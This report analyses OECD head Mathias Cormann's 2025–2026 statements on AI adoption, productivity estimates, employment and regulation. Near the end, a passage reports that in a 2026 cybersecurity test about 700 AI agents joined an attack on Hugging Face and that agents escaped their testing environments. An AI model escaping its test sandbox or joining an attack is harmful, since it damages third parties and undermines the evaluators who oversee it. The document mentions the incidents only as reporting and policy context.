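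In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter describe how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 of the reporting framework with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with it. They conclude that the framework can complement EU law but does not replace it. Both are outside contributors, so this is not the position of the OECD or of Cormann.

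Other OECD officials have spoken about the EU AI Act more directly. In *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit*, Sheehan described it as the first binding framework to cover AI across all sectors. In *EU's AI Act serves as global model, OECD official says*, Newman (2024) reported a senior official's prediction that it would influence other countries' rules. Cormann's own view can't be inferred from either remark.

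The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a binding treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) contains a draft resolution inviting eligible OECD countries to ratify it. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted the draft on 8 September 2026. The draft urges governments to follow both the treaty and the OECD's non-binding Principles, so its supporters evidently see no conflict between them. Cormann did not mention the treaty in New Delhi or in his opening speech to OECD ministers in June 2026.

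In that June speech, *2026 OECD Ministerial Council Meeting*, Cormann (2026) put "cutting red tape" first in a list of ways to raise productivity, ahead of skills, research and infrastructure. He was talking about industrial policy in general and did not connect the phrase with AI law, though readers could mistake it for opposition to AI regulation. He later listed "reinforcing leadership on digital transformation and AI governance" among the members' priorities for his second term, but did not say whether that governance should be binding.

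## The case for faster adoption, 2025 to 2026

Cormann has said a good deal about what governments stand to gain if firms adopt AI, but little about how strictly governments should regulate it. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg Television that he expected AI investment to keep rising and the spread of AI to have "a significant beneficial impact" on productivity growth. He listed tariffs, trade uncertainty and "other structural pressures" as downside risks, according to Bloomberg's *AI investment to keep rising and boost world economy, OECD says* (2025). He did not include the risks of AI itself, which is unsurprising in an interview about the world economy.

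He argued for adoption at greater length in 2026, in a speech in New Delhi and in essays for the G7 and Euronews.

### New Delhi, February 2026

On 20 February 2026 Cormann gave a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The OECD (2026) had announced that he would speak about how it helps governments, people and businesses in "harnessing the opportunities" of AI. The Digital Watch transcript of the speech is machine-generated, sometimes prints "IA" or "II" for "AI", and breaks off during his last sentence, so small details of the wording may be wrong.

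Cormann began with the economic gains, saying that with "a strong level of adoption" AI could raise labour productivity by up to one percentage point a year across OECD and G20 countries over the next decade. Big technology companies planned to invest almost three quarters of a trillion dollars in AI infrastructure that year. AI firms were receiving 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, up from 30% three years earlier.

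In October 2021 he had raised market concentration as a problem. In New Delhi he said that US firms attracted 75% of AI venture capital by deal value, but drew no conclusion from it. According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, he noted "concerning" concentration, but its own transcript contains no such remark.

Cormann said the OECD helps governments to develop "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety" policies. He did not explain "pro-safety", and the word "safety" appears nowhere else in the transcript. He came closest to explaining it in a short passage on tracking risks, which covered the incident counts and the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents. He also mentioned AI agents, which half of developers in recent surveys planned to use. He said agents needed to improve on security, privacy and accuracy "to support further adoption", treating these weaknesses mainly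 as obstacles to adoption.

### The Évian essay, June 2026

Cormann's essay for the G7 summit at Évian, *Restoring confidence, strengthening the foundations for resilience and growth*, appeared in the summit publication *G7 France*. It is mostly about concentrated supply chains, industrial subsidies, aid and an energy shock caused by conflict in the Middle East. In a short passage near the end, he wrote that AI could add between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in G7 countries, "depending on the pace of adoption".

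He argued that to get these gains, governments needed to invest in digital infrastructure and skills and establish "appropriate safeguards". He did not say what the safeguards should be or what they should prevent. Instead, he listed some OECD work, including the revision of the Hiroshima reporting framework, a tool to help small firms prepare for AI, and work on the safety of minors online.

Cormann's opening speech to OECD ministers that month had a similar emphasis. He said the "race for leadership in AI, semiconductors, and quantum" was intensifying and that no country could lead in AI technology on its own, but he did not mention any risks from AI.

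### The Euronews essay, September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Cormann addressed Europe directly in Euronews' *Europe cannot afford to miss AI transformation* (2026). According to its summary, AI could raise productivity, pay and living standards, "but only if Europe moves quickly to support its adoption". The full headline also includes the phrase "fiscal dividend", which presumably means the extra tax revenue from faster growth. Editors usually write headlines and summaries, so the wording may not be his.

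Two days earlier, around a meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin, The Irish Times' *EU cannot fall behind US again in latest tech revolution, commissioner warns* (2026) had reported much the same message about falling behind.

The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered the essay in *Генсек ОЭСР рассказал об эффектах от внедрения ИИ* (2026). According to the article, Cormann urged Europe to adopt AI actively because higher productivity would improve living standards as the working-age population shrinks. He also argued that the data do not support fears of mass unemployment.

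### What the productivity figures mean

The G7 range comes from OECD economists. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, explain that they multiply three quantities:

1. **The gain per task.** They assume that AI makes workers 30% more productive on average at tasks it can help with, based on the three most precise estimates from earlier studies.
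2. **Exposure.** This is the share of tasks that AI can speed up significantly. It is 50 to 80% in sectors such as finance and software, but only about 10 to 30% in farming, mining and construction.
3. **Adoption.** This is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business. Occasional help with an email does not count.

Suppose AI can help with 40% of tasks and adoption rises by 40 percentage points in ten years. The economy then becomes 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 4.8%, more efficient, a little under 0.5% a year. Output per worker rises by more, because more efficient firms also invest in more equipment. In the OECD's *Miracle or myth* (2024), an earlier estimate for the United States, the gain in labour productivity was about 1.5 times the gain in efficiency. The same ratio would give roughly 0.7 percentage points a year in this example.

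Filippucci and colleagues did this for three scenarios. The last column compounds their annual figures over a decade.

| Scenario | Adoption follows the path of | AI capabilities | Gain per year in the G7 | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | Language models as of 2023 | 0.2 to 0.4 points | 2 to 4% |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 2023 models with additional software | 0.5 to 1.0 points | 5 to 10% |
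| Fast | Mobile phones | 2023 models with additional software | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 8 to 14% |

The full range Cormann quoted therefore means output per worker would be about 2% to 14% higher after ten years than without AI. The pace of adoption, which he gave as the explanation, accounts for only part of this large difference. The slow scenario also assumes less capable AI than the other two. The range combines different countries too, so no G7 country could move from 0.2 to 1.3 points just by adopting AI faster. Italy and Japan, which rely less on finance and other knowledge-intensive services, gain 0.2 to 0.8 points, while the United States and the United Kingdom gain 0.4 to 1.3.

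An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year, the figure Cormann gave in New Delhi, would make output per worker about 10% higher after a decade. That would be a large gain for economies whose productivity has grown by only 1 to 1.5% a year in recent decades. Cormann correctly called the figure an upper limit that depended on strong adoption, but he did not name the study behind it or say how the gains would vary between countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, a 2025 OECD paper, warns that low-income and lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, risk benefiting less because they have fewer knowledge-intensive services.

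Other estimates vary widely. Filippucci and colleagues adapted the framework of the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate they cite as only about 0.1 points a year, or 1% over the decade. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise European productivity by about 1% over five years, according to Teșcan's *Inteligența artificială poate crește productivitatea Europei* (2026). This is about 0.2 points a year, the bottom of Cormann's G7 range. In December 2026, the vice-president of the European Central Bank said that rapid adoption could add 0.4 points to euro-area productivity growth, according to Business AM's *Une adoption plus rapide de l'IA pourrait considérablement accroître la productivité* (2026).

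The OECD's estimates could also be too low. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and Filippucci and colleagues cite work predicting much faster growth if AI surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The data so far are inconclusive. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* says that strong recent growth in US labour productivity may be an early, tentative sign of AI's effect.

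### Do his claims about jobs conflict?

In New Delhi, Cormann said AI adoption "carries the risk of job displacement for some" and repeated the figure that 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation. According to RIA Novosti, he wrote in the Euronews essay that OECD research had so far found no evidence that AI reduces overall employment. He added that vacancies had risen in the sectors that use AI most, and that young people's difficulties in finding work had only a limited connection with AI. RIA's headline, that AI does not make unemployment worse, was a stronger claim than the one it quoted from him.

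The two claims can both be true because the February warning was about what may happen to some workers, while the September claim was about total employment up to now. Total employment can stay the same if clerks lose their jobs and more electricians are hired. The OECD's July 2026 report on skills found that AI often complements human labour but that displacement remains a risk, especially in routine and repetitive jobs, according to MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026).

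Research from outside the OECD also supports the September claim. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, agree that aggregate data do not yet show immediate displacement, but they conclude more cautiously that the EU should collect better evidence and prepare for drastic scenarios. Participants in a workshop they describe included vacancies for junior staff among the signs to watch, since these could fall before total employment does. Rising vacancies in sectors that use a lot of AI are only moderately reassuring, because those sectors might have grown anyway.

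The employment claim fits less well with Cormann's call for speed. The evidence that AI has not reduced employment comes from a period when most firms were not yet using it intensively, and he wants that to change. If output per worker rises by 14%, firms can produce the same amount with about 12% fewer workers, so employment holds up only if they sell more or fewer people are looking for work. Europe's shrinking workforce makes the second more plausible, and Cormann was right to mention it. But a shrinking workforce does not help a 50-year-old whose skills are no longer in demand, so the case for faster adoption depends on the retraining Cormann had called for in February.

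He told the New Delhi audience that only 23% of adults with low literacy skills took part in "relevant AI training", compared with 61% of those with higher skills. He wanted courses to be more flexible, modular and suited to people's circumstances, and promoted a collection of policy examples that the OECD had written with the International Labour Organization.

These percentages may not measure training in AI, since it would be surprising if 61% of any broad group had already taken a course on it. OECD slides make a similar point about unequal access to "AI-related training", but their figures cover adult learning of every kind: 54% of people with higher education take part, compared with 19% of those who did not complete upper secondary school. The gap is worrying either way, because the people who most need new skills are the least likely to be learning them.

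### How his tone changed after Belgrade

Cormann's Belgrade speech, which the OECD published as *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2024), is the best baseline because it is a full text from before this period. The table compares how it and two of the 2026 texts treat risks.

| Risk | Belgrade, December 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Évian essay, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
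| Ethics | Named without an example | Absent | Absent |
| Jobs | One phrase | Longest passage on any risk | Absent |
| Security | General threats and digital security | A weakness of AI agents | No threat named |
| Privacy | Named | A weakness of AI agents | Absent |
| Competition and inequality | Named | Unequal access to training | Absent |
| Energy use of AI | One of four work priorities | Absent | Absent |
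| AI incidents | 53-fold rise | Rise from 92 to 324 a month | Absent |
| Minors' safety online | Absent | Absent | Mentioned as OECD work |

The table leaves out the Euronews essay because RIA covered only its points about jobs and productivity, and the essay may also have discussed risks.

All three texts in the table put AI's benefits before its risks. In Belgrade, Cormann listed the risks immediately after the benefits, whereas in New Delhi he moved on to investment and OECD projects and came to job displacement only towards the end. By a rough count, risks and responses to them make up between a fifth and a quarter of each speech, though in New Delhi he named fewer kinds of risk and said more about jobs. The Évian essay gives risks much less space than either speech and mentions safeguards only as one of the conditions for growth.

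Cormann may have become less worried about AI, but the evidence is weak. He also focused on growth in October 2021, so the long list of risks he gave in Belgrade may have been the exception.

The difference in audience is probably a better explanation. Belgrade was a meeting of AI policy specialists. The Évian essay appeared in a section on macroeconomic and financial policy, and the Euronews essay coincided with a debate among finance ministers. In New Delhi, the occasion most like Belgrade, Cormann gave risk about as much space as he had before. OECD members were also asking for growth. When Cormann listed their priorities for his second term in June 2026, productivity and competitiveness came first.

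The summits had also changed. An OECD article described the New Delhi meeting as a "clear shift" in the series, as policy makers moved from principles to putting them into practice. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* likewise concluded that discussion was moving beyond "narrow safety concerns" towards deployment and economic development. This shift fits the theme of Cormann's keynote but does not explain everything he left out. He did not mention energy use in New Delhi, though he had made it a priority in Belgrade. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026), the summit's declaration, which 89 countries and the EU endorsed, included the energy efficiency of AI systems.

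### Loss of control, catastrophic misuse and autonomous agents

In the Belgrade speech, the New Delhi transcript, the Évian essay and the June 2026 speech to ministers, Cormann did not discuss people losing control of advanced AI or using AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by developing a biological weapon. His references in Belgrade to "potential security threats" and "digital security risks" are too general to count as discussion of either. RIA's account of the Euronews essay mentions neither subject.

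In New Delhi, Cormann cited the OECD's new work on agents, venture capital, national AI policies and due diligence. He did not cite a paper the OECD had released earlier that month, which explored how AI might advance or slow down by 2030. The omission is modest evidence about his priorities, since he spoke for less than eight minutes.

His silence on the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents is weaker evidence, because most of these texts predate them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported the following month. Of the texts discussed here, only the Euronews essay is later than that. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, has since acknowledged that agents escaping their testing environments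 have intensified the debate about AI's risks, but it is not a statement by Cormann.

Cormann may have addressed these subjects elsewhere. The OECD's *AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2026* (2026), for instance, lists him as giving the welcoming remarks on 30 March.

Speakers can raise AI risks with an economic audience. In a speech at London Business School, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers, compared AI to a "democratised nuclear arms race" and warned that "potentially malicious individuals" could gain access to advanced capabilities. The Brussels Times' *EU faces AI reckoning, Eurogroup president warns* (2026) reported that he also spoke at length about investment and productivity.
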